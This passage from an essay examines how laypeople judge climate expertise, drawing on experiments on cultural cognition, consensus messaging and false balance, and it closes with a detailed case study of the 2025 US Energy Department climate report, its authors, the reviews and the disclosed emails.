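Anderson blames the missing disposition on misleading news reports, on the tendency of people with different politics to live apart and read different things, and on cultural cognition, the tendency to judge factual claims and the people who make them by how well they fit one's values. The idea of cultural cognition comes from the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues, who sort people's values on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to concern for the community. They expect hierarchical individualists to doubt environmental dangers, because accepting them would justify regulating business. They expect egalitarian communitarians to believe in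 them readily, because people in this group already distrust business and welcome regulation.

Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested this on about 1,500 American adults in a 2011 study. Participants imagined that a friend was thinking of reading a book to help him make up his mind about global warming. They saw a photograph of the book's fictional author and a list of his credentials, which closely resembled Richard Lindzen's: a Harvard doctorate, a professorship in meteorology at MIT and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They also read a randomly assigned excerpt that described the risk from climate change as either high or low. Participants then said whether they agreed that the author was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable" expert.

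| Participants | Agreed when the author described high risk | Agreed when he described low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical individualists | 23% | 86% |

The author ranks near the top of Anderson's expertise ranking whichever excerpt he wrote. Yet changing the excerpt shifted hierarchical individualists' judgments of his expertise by 63 percentage points and egalitarian communitarians' by 38. Both groups judged his credentials by his conclusion, when they should have done the reverse. The people who accepted the mainstream view of climate risk were therefore not simply better at recognizing experts.

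Kahan and his colleagues think this explains why each side believes that science supports it. Anderson reports that in the same study, hierarchical individualists were 59.2 percent less likely than egalitarian communitarians to perceive a scientific consensus that humans were causing global warming. Such a difference can arise even if hardly anyone rejects science, as long as people remember the scientists who seemed like experts to them and forget the others.

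However, it can be reasonable to judge a source partly by what it says. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that the risk is high, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that an author with these credentials is reliable. Reliable authors get such questions right 90 percent of the time, and unreliable ones 50 percent. The reader can then update on what the author says:

- If he says the risk is high, the chance that he is reliable is (0.8 × 0.82) / (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 87 percent.
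- If he says it is low, the chance is (0.8 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 59 percent.

A reader who began 90 percent sure that the risk was low would get the same numbers in reverse. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference comes from values and how much from earlier beliefs, which people may have picked up from sources they had some reason to trust. The experiment also tested only credentials. Participants learned nothing about what other scientists thought, which is the evidence Anderson gives the most weight.

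### Telling people about the consensus

Other researchers have tested the effect of consensus directly by telling people what percentage of climate scientists agree. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues call perceived agreement a "gateway belief". In their model, hearing the figure raises people's estimate of the agreement, the higher estimate makes them more likely to believe that warming is real and human-caused and to worry about it, and this belief and worry increase their support for public action.

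They tested the model in 2015 on about 1,100 Americans. The message raised estimates of the agreement by about 13 percentage points, and the statistical model estimated that this increase in turn affected support for action. Kahan (2017) reanalyzed the data and objected that the original paper had not compared the groups on the most important outcomes, beliefs about climate change and support for action. People who saw the message didn't differ significantly from the control group on either. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, replied that the message had directly influenced key beliefs and indirectly affected support for action, and they supported this with a large replication.

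The two sides could read the same data differently because an indirect effect is the product of two numbers. Suppose the message raises people's estimate of the agreement by 15 points, and people who estimate it ten points higher tend to score one point higher on support for action. The estimated indirect effect is then 15 times 0.1, or a gain of 1.5 points in support. But the researchers randomized only the message. People who already want climate action may give higher estimates because they want it, in which case raising someone's estimate wouldn't raise their support. Comparing the two groups' support directly avoids this problem, but a small effect can easily go undetected in a sample of 1,100.

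Larger studies have mostly settled how much people's views change when they are told that scientists agree. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change and other contested subjects. Consensus messages raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. A consensus message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, and worry by about 0.05, though the increase in worry could have been due to chance. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis didn't make it more effective.

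An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate than about 68 percent of those who didn't. For belief, an effect of 0.10 means that the average person who saw the message scored higher than only 54 percent of the control group. So at most about a fifth of the effect on perceived agreement carries over to belief, and the effect on perceived agreement may itself be partly due to people repeating a number they have just read. The message can change beliefs, as van der Linden argued, but it does very little for policy, as Kahan argued.

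In the 27 countries, the message worked better among people with right-leaning views and among those with less trust in climate scientists, partly because their first estimates were lower and had more room to rise. This counts against Kahan's theory. If people accepted only experts who share their values, the message should have failed with conservatives or even pushed them further away.

Other short interventions don't work much better than a consensus message. Also in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a study comparing 11 of them, including a consensus message, among about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The most effective intervention for belief in climate change strengthened it by only 2.3 percentage points. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Many participants already accepted climate change,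 which left little room for improvement. A single message is also a weak treatment compared with years of news coverage.

### False balance in the news

Much of that coverage obscured the consensus through false balance, which means giving two sides similar weight when the experts overwhelmingly favor one. Anderson cites a study in which nearly 60 percent of climate articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether warming existed or what caused it, compared with 9 percent in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland. She explains that false balance misleads readers because people in ordinary conversation assume that speakers don't tell them more than they need to know. If a reporter quotes a contrarian, readers therefore infer that the contrarian's opinion bears on whether the claim is true.

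An obvious remedy is to quote both sides but say how many experts support each. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this with films and economics in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told The Narwhal that he had climate change in mind but wanted subjects on which people's existing opinions would interfere less.

In the film experiments, all participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. Some also read one very positive and one very negative comment, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments. Everyone then estimated the films' average ratings. Those who had read the comments distinguished less sharply between the five good films and the five mediocre ones. In the version that made people attend closely to the comments, the estimates for the good films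 averaged 84.0 out of 100 among those who had read them, compared with 88.9 among those who saw only the numbers. Estimates for the mediocre films were almost the same in both groups.

In the economics experiment, each of 393 participants saw how a panel of leading economists had judged one of four statements. The economists mostly agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93 percent thought that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38 percent thought that raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed. Half the participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. The comments made the economists seem less united on the statements they mostly agreed on, but made little difference on the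 others. The comments also made people less likely to say that there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

These effects were small, but Koehler had made the task unusually easy by printing the exact figures next to the comments, whereas news readers often have to remember what experts think. His results also show that people can misjudge a consensus without cultural cognition, since reviews of an unnamed film have no bearing on anyone's view of a good society. To explain the effects, Koehler suggests that people may not consider that someone picked a comment because it was unusual, or may assume that two sides have equal support. Hearing a conflict may also make them less certain in general.

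Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) then ran three experiments on climate change itself. Reading contrarian views lowered people's estimate of the consensus, even when the mainstream view appeared alongside them, and the contrarian's level of expertise made no difference. This counts against the expertise ranking, because participants had evidence about the contrarian's expertise and did not use it. A statement about the weight of expert opinion did help. In an announcement from Northwestern University (2022), Rapp said that people reminded of the consensus "take that up and they use it". In their study that warned people about fake experts, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker also found that false balance lowered perceived agreement.

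### Levy: the criteria only pass on existing trust

Levy thinks the trouble lies in the capacity. Anderson and Goldman wanted criteria that would give a layperson grounds for saying that one person trusts well and another badly. Levy denies that their criteria can do this. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. To use a criterion in a lasting dispute, a novice has to settle a further question, such as whether the experts agree for good reasons or whose interests distort their judgment more.
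2. Answering that question takes expertise, or the word of someone the novice already trusts.
3. A novice who answers it without expertise is doing what an epistemic trespasser does, and the resulting judgment is just as unreliable.
4. A novice who relies on trusted sources merely extends that trust to new people and claims, so if it began in the wrong place, it will end there too.

According to this argument, contrarians' followers use the criteria as conscientiously as anyone else. Levy compares a viewer of Fox News with a reader of the *New York Times*. Both see an expert's name and institution and, without looking up the expert's publications, reasonably assume that an outlet they trust has done the checking. Sponsors of doubt can supply the same cues by finding people with real credentials and setting up their own institutions and prizes.

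Levy thinks that laypeople who trust the right sources can gain knowledge from them, even if they cannot show that those sources are the right ones. Reminders to check credentials or funding can help these people. Everyone else needs to trust better sources, and he admits that "trust well" may not be very useful advice.

Kahan's experiment fits the fourth step, since both groups used credentials and reached opposite results. But it doesn't fit Levy's explanation that people respond to credentials from institutions they trust. Hierarchical individualists accepted credentials from MIT and the National Academy of Sciences when the author played down the risk, so they didn't distrust those institutions. They were judging the author by his conclusion. Levy could answer that their trust in earlier sources had shaped what they believed about the risk, as in the calculation with the 90 percent reader.

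The consensus experiments are harder for Levy to explain. If the criteria don't work for people who start on the wrong side, those people should ignore the 97 percent figure, but they raised their estimates of the consensus more than others did. Their beliefs about climate change then shifted only slightly. Some may have reacted like the contrarian who concedes that scientists agree but calls it groupthink, and Levy's explanation fits them well.

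Levy also claims that people already use the criteria about as well as anyone can expect. The false-balance experiments suggest otherwise. Participants gave contrarians the same weight whatever their expertise, but people in the earlier experiment on the Oregon Petition discounted the petition after learning how few signers were climate scientists. So people left useful evidence unused until someone pointed it out. Levy could reply that they trusted the researchers who told them. They did, so the criteria can't replace trust altogether. But participants who had never heard of the researchers still took their word on a checkable fact, so the trust they needed was quite ordinary.

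### Believing in order to belong

In earlier work, Levy (2019) explained how people come to trust the wrong sources. Even toddlers prefer to learn from people who have been accurate before and who seem to wish them well. Once climate change became a partisan issue, scientists who affirmed it seemed to conservatives like political opponents who didn't wish them well. On this account, conservatives who reject the science are following a sensible rule that, through bad luck, leads them to distrust the scientists.

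De Cruz thinks this account is incomplete because people also accept beliefs that make it easier to belong to a group, even when they doubt they are true. She points to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. The rest of the group, who were working for Asch, sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with it on some rounds but not on others. Interviews afterward showed that they had been confident which line was right, and some had apologized to the others for disagreeing. De Cruz concludes that they were trying to be both truthful and cooperative.

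She also rejects Kahan's theory as a full explanation, because conservative values already existed in 1998, when the parties hardly differed on climate. She cites a study of news outlets popular with Republicans, in which most contrarian messages appeared without fake experts. Republican positions against climate change appeared in 25 percent of a sample of coverage under the first President Bush and in more than 40 percent during Obama's second term. Voters seem to have learned their party's position from politicians. This makes the expertise ranking less useful, since a viewer who follows a party leader isn't asking who the experts are. But politicians may themselves have relied on contrarian experts, as Senator Inhofe did when his staff compiled their list.

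De Cruz disagrees with Kahan less than she suggests. He too has argued that people have much to lose by breaking with their group. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but a rural pastor or a university lecturer who states an opinion that their group rejects can lose friends and perhaps a job. It may therefore be in someone's interest to believe what their neighbors believe, although a country full of people who do this will make bad policy.

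De Cruz proposes a way to test her theory against Levy's. Researchers would find an expert from the other political side whom people consider as competent and well-meaning as one from their own. Levy's theory predicts that people will believe both experts equally, while De Cruz's predicts that they will believe the one from the other side less. The experiment would be useful, but it might be hard to find people who rate a political opponent as equally well-meaning.

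### Is it legitimate to market science?

If facts about experts persuade so few people, scientists and governments may turn to advertising techniques, such as matching the message and speaker to each audience. The philosopher Robin McKenna discussed such "science marketing" in 2021. He thinks science-based policy is harder to reconcile with democracy than Anderson supposed, because public acceptance doesn't make a policy legitimate if officials obtained it by illegitimate means.

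McKenna doubts the common objection that marketing undermines intellectual autonomy, the ability to think for oneself. He argues that careful use of targeted methods needn't stop people from developing that ability and may even help them do so. For example, a conservative who can consider the evidence without feeling attacked is probably thinking more freely than one who stopped listening when regulation was mentioned.

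This defense works best when the message is true and the technique only gets people to listen. It is weaker when the technique would work equally well for a falsehood, because the technique then gives the audience no more reason to believe the message. Contrarians can hire the same advertising agencies. One practical check is whether the technique would still work if the audience knew why it was chosen. A scientist who openly says he is a conservative talking to conservatives would pass, but an anonymous campaign made to look like a grassroots movement would not.

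### Remedies and the evidence for them

Anderson proposed several remedies but called them speculative, since researchers had studied what misleads people more than what helps them. One was to offer policies that appeal to people with different values. Kahan had suggested including nuclear power among the responses to climate change because individualists see it as a triumph of human ingenuity. He and his colleagues later tested a related idea on about 3,000 people in the United States and England. Participants disagreed less about whether a climate study was valid if they had first read about geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to cool the planet) than if they had first read about limits on emissions. Everyone saw the same climate evidence, so the result supports the view that people resist the expected policy more than the science.

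Another remedy was deliberative polling, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups and questions experts. Anderson cites Europolis, which brought together about 350 people from across the European Union in 2009. Their support for major action to cut emissions rose substantially. In 2021 James Fishkin, the Stanford University political scientist who developed the method, and his colleagues held a similar event for 962 Americans. Opinions shifted significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly toward doing more about climate change.

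These changes are much larger than any short message has produced, but participants had days of discussion instead of a few sentences to read. The organizers had also chosen the experts and checked the briefing material, so a deliberative poll tests what citizens do with good information, not whether they can tell experts from contrarians on their own. It can also reach only a tiny part of the population.

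Trusted messengers could reach more people. Anderson suggested that conservative Christians would listen to the evangelical preacher Rick Warren more readily than to Al Gore. Most of the evidence De Cruz found concerned subjects other than climate change. Mormon students who took biology from a professor who discussed his own faith, and explained that Mormon doctrine was neutral on evolution, finished the semester understanding evolution better than students whose professor wasn't openly religious. In another study, conservatives were more likely to accept that Obama had not raised taxes if they heard it from Fox News.

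Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans in two competitive congressional districts became several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change was real, human-caused and harmful after a month of online advertisements. The advertisements featured speakers such as an evangelical climate scientist, a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman. The result is more convincing because the campaign ran outside the laboratory. But trusted speakers persuade people because of who they are, and contrarians have trusted speakers too.

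A different approach is to explain the science. De Cruz describes experiments by the psychologists Michael Ranney and Dav Clark, who found that very few Americans could say how greenhouse gases warm the planet. After a short explanation, more people accepted global warming, and in several of the experiments acceptance rose as much among conservatives as among liberals. Such an explanation gives people a little first-order understanding, which philosophers had mostly dismissed. Someone who knows the mechanism still can't settle a dispute about clouds, but can see that the basic idea isn't a political invention. De Cruz expects the effect to fade once people go back to friends who disagree, unless schools keep reinforcing it.

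Journalists may be able to do the most, since they choose which experts the public hears. Anderson wanted them to state the facts first, to report false denials only as denials, and to drop balance where the consensus is overwhelming. She feared that repeating a false claim to refute it could strengthen belief in it. That fear now looks exaggerated. De Cruz cites a study of more than 10,000 people in which corrections moved beliefs toward the facts and didn't backfire. Anderson's advice about balance has held up better, since even exact figures didn't undo the damage from balance in Koehler's experiments.

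The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, written for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, recommends Anderson's criteria to other reporters. While covering the COVID-19 pandemic, he often couldn't judge what scientists told him. Reporters are better placed than Anderson's citizen because they can phone other specialists to ask about a source. One of his examples shows how they could use the criteria. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, decided against giving the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, citing a large scientific literature on its dangers. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that anyone able to search a medical database could have seen that the critical papers were old and rare. A leading critic had also claimed that nobody had ever proved HIV existed, which is the kind of warning sign Anderson lists.

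Others whom Time interviewed or read were doubtful. The political theorist Alfred Moore told him that "there are no shortcuts" and that reporters can't avoid some judgment of the substance. The journalism scholar Zvi Reich was once cautiously optimistic about such criteria, but now thinks they work only "arbitrarily". He wants reporters to build a standing panel of trusted experts in different fields. The philosopher Keith Harris warns that conspiracy theorists are often very good at answering objections, while real experts may refuse to debate them. A reporter who judged only by who replies would then choose the wrong side. Nobody has tested whether reporters who use the criteria choose better sources.

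Levy would rather change the information that reaches people than train them to judge it. When towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, food laws, trade associations and stock exchanges partly replaced personal reputation. He wants something similar for knowledge, so that reliable news outlets reach more people and real experts are easier to notice than charlatans. De Cruz also considers this the most promising approach, and for climate she would start by regulating the media and giving contrarians less of a platform.

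The comparison with food is only partly reassuring, because an inspector can test milk for water, but a regulator who ranks news outlets by reliability has to decide which experts to believe. Contrarians would also call the ranking proof of censorship. Levy acknowledges that governments or companies with this power would be tempted to abuse it. A government that sided with the contrarians could use the same rules to make climate scientists harder to hear.

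## The 2025 US Energy Department climate report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy released *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, a 141-page report by its Climate Working Group, five contrarians whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had handpicked. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report in a proposal to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that six greenhouse gases threaten public health. Federal limits on emissions of these gases from cars, trucks and power plants depended on that finding.

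The evidence about the authors became public in three stages, so this case shows how soon each of Anderson's criteria could help. The report came out on July 29, 2025, other scientists had published replies by the end of September, and the authors' emails became available in January 2026, after a court ordered the government to release them.

### What readers could see on July 29

The authors' qualifications were easy to look up because Curry (2025) announced the report on her blog that day and linked to all five biographies. Judith Curry is a climatologist and professor emerita at the Georgia Institute of Technology. John Christy and Roy Spencer maintain the satellite temperature record that the Oregon Petition's review had relied on. All three have long publication records in the field and belong at level six or seven of the expertise ranking, as high as many of their critics. Steven Koonin,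 a physicist who had been BP's chief scientist and then an Energy Department official under Obama, and Ross McKitrick, the economist who had criticized the hockey stick graph, are at level three or four. Someone who checked only credentials would have found much more to respect in this report than in the Oregon Petition.

The consensus figures were not much use either. The five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. But as Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025) explained, they disagreed with most researchers about how much carbon dioxide benefits plants, whether climate change is making hurricanes more intense, and how little warming a doubling of carbon dioxide might cause. Scientists with those views could have answered yes in Doran and Zimmerman's survey, so anyone who quoted the 97 percent figure against the report was refuting a claim the five hadn't made.

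The choice of authors was more revealing. Even if one climate scientist in ten shared their outlook, five chosen at random would all share it only about once in 100,000 tries (0.1⁵ = 0.00001). Wright must have chosen them for their views, or for something closely connected with them. Their agreement with one another is therefore no evidence of what experts in general think.

Wright gave a different reason in a foreword quoted in The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025), saying he had chosen the authors "for their rigor, honesty, and willingness to elevate the debate". Readers new to the subject had no particular reason to doubt this. People who followed it recognized the names. In *The new DOE climate report*, a post on the blog *...and Then There's Physics*, the blogger said he could have guessed many of them ten years earlier.

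Anyone could see the sponsor's interest. Wright is a former fracking executive, and EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, had said that the aim was "driving a dagger straight into the heart of the climate change religion" (Michigan Public, 2025). Readers could also see that no outside scientists had reviewed the report. The department advertised an "internal peer-review period" but refused to name the reviewers (Waldman, 2026, *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show*). By contrast, hundreds of scientists write the IPCC's reports, which go through several rounds of review. The department did invite public comments for 30 days, a step Robinson did not take before mailing out his review.

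So on the first day, a careful layperson had good reasons not to rely on the report, but no evidence that anything in it was false.

### Other scientists reply

That evidence arrived on September 2, when Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University released a review of more than 400 pages by over 85 scientists. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp 2025) argues that the report's five authors cherry-picked evidence, overemphasized uncertainties and misquoted research. Some of the reviewers had written papers that the DOE report cited. Their testimony is useful to laypeople because scientists usually know what they found in their own studies.

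The reviewers had organized themselves to answer the report, so they don't count as 85 independent witnesses. But Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, complained that their review was only "loosely coordinated" and that its sections varied in quality. The loose coordination is a reason to give the review more weight, because it suggests that the contributors worked separately. They included Richard Tol, an economist who had spent years attacking Cook's 97 percent figure and so was unlikely to defend climate scientists out of loyalty. When Curry told her coauthors that Tol had called the report "Not your best work", Spencer replied that he had thought Tol was on "our side".

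The American Meteorological Society listed five "foundational flaws" in a statement, including an unrepresentative choice of authors and selective use of findings. Curry answered that representativeness is a political matter, and that nobody on the committee behind the statement was a recognizable climate scientist. Her second point is a fair use of the expertise ranking. Her first is half right. An unrepresentative group can still be correct, but laypeople who can't check the science need to know whether the authors represent other experts, because otherwise they can't infer anything about the field from the authors' agreement.

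Curry also asked whether the society wanted the government to cut research budgets further, and suggested that it work with the Trump administration instead. Contrarians had long argued that scientists exaggerate warming to win government grants. If Curry was right about the risk, scientists in 2025 could protect their grants by keeping quiet, so their criticism deserves the extra weight that laypeople should give to testimony against a sponsor's interest.

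In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also published a report, concluding that the endangerment finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and was now supported by stronger evidence. Anderson treats reports like this as good evidence of a consensus. Unlike the surveys of scientists, the Academies' report also addressed the disputed question of whether greenhouse gases cause harm.

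Contrarians responded by applying Anderson's criteria to the Academies. In August 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about bias and conflicts of interest in the Academies' review, according to Watts Up With That?'s *Comer Demands National Academy of Sciences Turn Over Withheld Documents* (2026). He argued that the Academies had meant to influence Congress, the courts and federal agencies. No doubt they had, but Wright also meant to influence policy, so that aim doesn't distinguish the two reports. A layperson who hears both accusations learns more from asking who reviewed each report before publication and whether the reviewers could insist on changes.

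### Three charges and the authors' answers

One of the earliest complaints came from Zeke Hausfather. The report reproduced a diagram from his paper comparing old climate projections with observations, to show that forecasters had overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be in the air. It left out the paper's main finding, that the models had predicted the warming well. Curry replied, "sorry Zeke, that's not how it works". She is right that researchers may cite one result from a paper without repeating the rest. But the five authors were arguing that scientists had exaggerated future warming, and the omitted finding was evidence against this. A layperson could have confirmed the omission by reading the paper's abstract.

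The second charge was that the authors had picked a region where climate models do worst. The report showed that models had predicted too much warming in the Corn Belt, the farming region of the American Midwest. Curry answered, "Well yes," because the region is economically important and the models perform poorly there. That is a good reason to study the Corn Belt, but the authors also used it as evidence that models in general predict too much warming. Someone who checks enough regions will find one where even excellent models do badly.

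The third dispute is much harder for a layperson to judge. The authors wrote that US tide gauges, which measure the height of the sea at the coast, "in aggregate show no obvious acceleration". The 85 scientists spent 20 pages arguing that sea level rise is accelerating and that the gauges show it. Curry answered with a new paper that tested gauges around the world and found no statistically significant acceleration at about 95 percent of suitable locations.

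Her answer sounds decisive, but it depends on how well a single gauge can detect acceleration. Suppose the rise really is accelerating, but at each gauge the acceleration is only 0.3 times the standard error, the typical size of the error in estimating it. A standard test would then find nothing significant at about 94 percent of the gauges. Averaging 100 gauges with independent errors would reduce the standard error to a tenth, so the acceleration would now be this many times as large as the error:

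0.3 × √100 = 3

Chance alone would produce a result that large less than once in 300 tries. Real gauges share some errors, because the same winds and currents affect neighboring coasts, so averaging helps less than this calculation implies. Still, we would expect roughly Curry's 95 percent whether there was no acceleration or a real but modest one. Her figure also can't settle a claim about the gauges "in aggregate", because it comes from testing them one by one.

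The 85 scientists had written that the absence of significant trends in extreme weather doesn't mean that nothing is changing. In a related objection, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied that it does mean that, because the IPCC defines climate change as a change that can be identified, for example by statistical tests. That definition sets when scientists may report a change, but a change can happen before anyone has enough data to identify it.

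Pielke thought both documents contained strong and weak claims. He found several errors in the scientists' review and considered the department's report "pretty strong" on emission scenarios and extreme weather, his own subjects. His opinion is useful because he didn't fully endorse either side. However, the report had cited his research, and according to RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026), department officials had briefed him privately about the group's work in June. Readers could see the citations at once but learned about the briefing only from the lawsuit.

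Curry did more than repeat herself, drafting a new paragraph on tornadoes and a new subsection on hurricanes and deleting several sentences about the sun. She praised the 85 scientists for "actually behaving like scientists", but after skimming their review she wrote that she wouldn't change any of the report's conclusions. Her response is not dialogic irrationality by Anderson's test, because she gave reasons. But a layperson would need to know some statistics to see what was missing from her answer about the tide gauges.

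### What the emails added

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two advocacy groups, had sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. This 1972 law requires committees that advise the government to meet in public, open their records and include a fair balance of views. In its complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) objected that the department had kept the Climate Working Group's existence secret for months.

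Wright disbanded the group on September 3, the day after the public comment period ended. Gavin Schmidt (2025), in *DOE CWG Report “Moot”?*, saw this as an attempt to make the lawsuit moot. The lawsuit went ahead, and on September 17 Judge William Young ruled that the law applied, and the government had to hand over the records. The plaintiffs first published about 700 pages that they had selected, then put more than 100,000 pages online in March 2026 (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Records of Trump Administration’s Illegal "Climate Working Group" Available Online*, 2026). Anyone who suspected them of selecting unfairly could now check, which was impossible with the emails stolen from the University of East Anglia.

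Travis Fisher, who had joined the department from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, organized the work. In an April 2025 email, he told the authors that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. He also promised that nobody at the agency would micromanage them and that he would try to preserve every word they wrote. The Environmental Defense Fund (2026) quotes the email in a submission to EPA. Fisher could make these promises because officials had chosen authors whose conclusions were easy to predict.

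Spencer wrote that month that he hoped the report would provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the endangerment finding into question. He thought that nearly two decades of new science justified the doubt, though his words recall the tobacco executive who called doubt his product. Later in the message, he warned that the group would lose the scientific argument if a vote or the number of published citations decided it. In May he added that "the other side will always have more publications than us". Curry had a similar worry about a second project, a critique of the National Climate Assessment, which Congress requires every four years. She thought it would be hard for five scientists to declare the work of 500 inadequate, "no matter how much cherry picking we identify".

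The authors therefore expected laypeople who counted experts and publications to side against them. They considered this unfair, and Spencer would presumably say that the majority is wrong. Still, Wright could find three qualified climate scientists but not a majority, and the authors' emails are good evidence that consensus is harder to imitate than credentials.

Some of the emails resemble the ones that embarrassed Phil Jones. Koonin reminded his coauthors that the public could request messages sent to department addresses and urged them to keep future emails among themselves. Unlike Jones, he didn't ask anyone to delete anything, but he too wanted to keep critics from reading the group's correspondence. McKitrick wrote that he wanted to hold readers' faces in something "until their limbs stop twitching". *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* (McKitrick 2026), a defense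 of the group, explains that he meant 12 pages of extracts from IPCC reports on extreme weather, which others in the group had questioned the need for. Like Jones's "trick", the phrase sounds worse out of context, and McKitrick's explanation is believable because he went on to say that readers would then be receptive to the rest of the material.

### The department's reviewers and an AI tool

The records were most useful on peer review. On Saturday, July 19, Fisher (2025, *Review of CWG Report*) emailed the authors to say that he had sent their draft to five reviewers at national laboratories and three at the department's Office of Science. He wanted the reviewers' comments by the end of Monday. After reading the first set, he wrote, "it's my hunch that most comments will be rejected". He asked the authors to make each suggested change or explain why not, but assured them that they had the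 final say. A journal's reviewers have more influence because an editor can refuse to publish the paper.

The reviewers found many of the faults that the 85 scientists identified six weeks later. *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026) reports that one reviewer called the criticism of climate models "unjustified" and another thought it misleading to discuss faster plant growth without the drawbacks of climate change. A third called it "hypocritical" of Wright to accuse others of mixing science with policy and then declare in his foreword that climate change was not the greatest threat facing humanity. Others objected that the report covered little of the research since 2020 and cited blogs and its authors' own unreviewed work. At least two said they couldn't fully assess the report. Because the reviewers worked for the department that was about to publish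 it, they had more to lose than outside critics, and they had no reason to think the public would read their comments.

McKitrick told Waldman that the authors went through all the comments carefully and revised the draft accordingly. RealClimate's writers say the comments led only to trivial edits. *Responses to DOE reviewers* (Koonin, 2025) includes the draft the reviewers received, so these accounts can be tested. One reviewer called the claim about tide gauges misleading, but the sentence in the draft's summary is identical to the one Curry later quoted from the published report. In the sentence about plants, the authors changed "greening" the planet to "contributing to" greening it. These two sentences support RealClimate's account, but being sure would require comparing the full draft with the published report.

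The report's authors may not have been free to change much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Newly Disclosed Records Show Trump Administration’s Unlawful Actions* (2026) reports that EPA asked that no major edits be made that would change the page numbers, because it was already citing an earlier draft. If so, the department was advertising a peer review that came too late to affect the main text.

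DeSmog's *Trump EPA Abandons Climate Working Group Report in Endangerment Finding Repeal* (2026) reports that the authors also asked an AI tool to check a draft for "scientific accuracy and potential bias". The output described one section as "heavy-hitting" but noted that it misinterpreted government projections. It rated another section "Mixed Quality" and listed "cherry-picked references" to studies by McKitrick and Christy, as well as contrary studies that the authors had omitted. Curry was delighted and called the review "far better than what we would get from 'real' scientists".

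DeSmog, a website that investigates opponents of climate policy, says the group responded by changing the draft's tone, and quotes a member who had tried to "take out the snarkiness". But in the emails, Christy uses that phrase about a passage on heavy rainfall he had written for the critique of the National Climate Assessment. DeSmog may have connected two unrelated messages, or the tool may have reviewed that critique instead of the department's report. In either case, a tool the authors had chosen and admired produced a review saying that they were citing their own work selectively.

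Even without this evidence, laypeople had reason to distrust the report. By the end of September they knew that the sponsor wanted a particular answer, that the authors were unrepresentative and that many specialists, including some the report misquoted, rejected their work. The claim of internal peer review had counted in the report's favor before the lawsuit, when nobody outside could check it, but the emails made it another reason for distrust.

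### The ruling and the authors' defense

On January 30, 2026, Judge Young ruled that the department had broken the advisory committee law by letting the group meet in secret. The plaintiffs had counted at least 18 such meetings. The government had argued that the group was only exchanging facts and information, which the law allows, but Young found that it had given the department "substantive policy 'advice and recommendations'". He did not rule on whether the group's claims about the climate were true.

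McKitrick rejects the charge of secrecy, pointing out that the IPCC chooses its authors in private and forbids reviewers to share drafts before publication, and that journals also keep their reviews confidential. His group, by contrast, expected the public to read its draft, the comments and the replies. The comparison is reasonable with regard to confidentiality, but the IPCC names its authors while they are still working, and they have to answer reviewers they didn't choose. EPA had built its proposal on the group's draft before the public knew the group existed.

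He also denies that anyone ordered the authors to attack the endangerment finding. He says they demanded and received complete editorial independence, never met the EPA team, and asked the government to publish their report separately from the proposed repeal. Fisher's emails support him on editorial independence, and he may well have had no contact with EPA, since Fisher acted as the go-between. But the authors knew what their report was for. The preface to their July draft says they had focused on whether carbon dioxide emissions "endanger the U.S. public". Spencer told Waldman, "We were kept in the dark about how our report would be used", although in April he had advised his coauthors to say what each section might mean for decisions about the endangerment finding.

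Spencer's better argument is that governments use IPCC reports as tools too, so it would be hypocritical to criticize his group for writing something useful to policymakers. As with the Academies, a political purpose by itself is weak evidence against a report.

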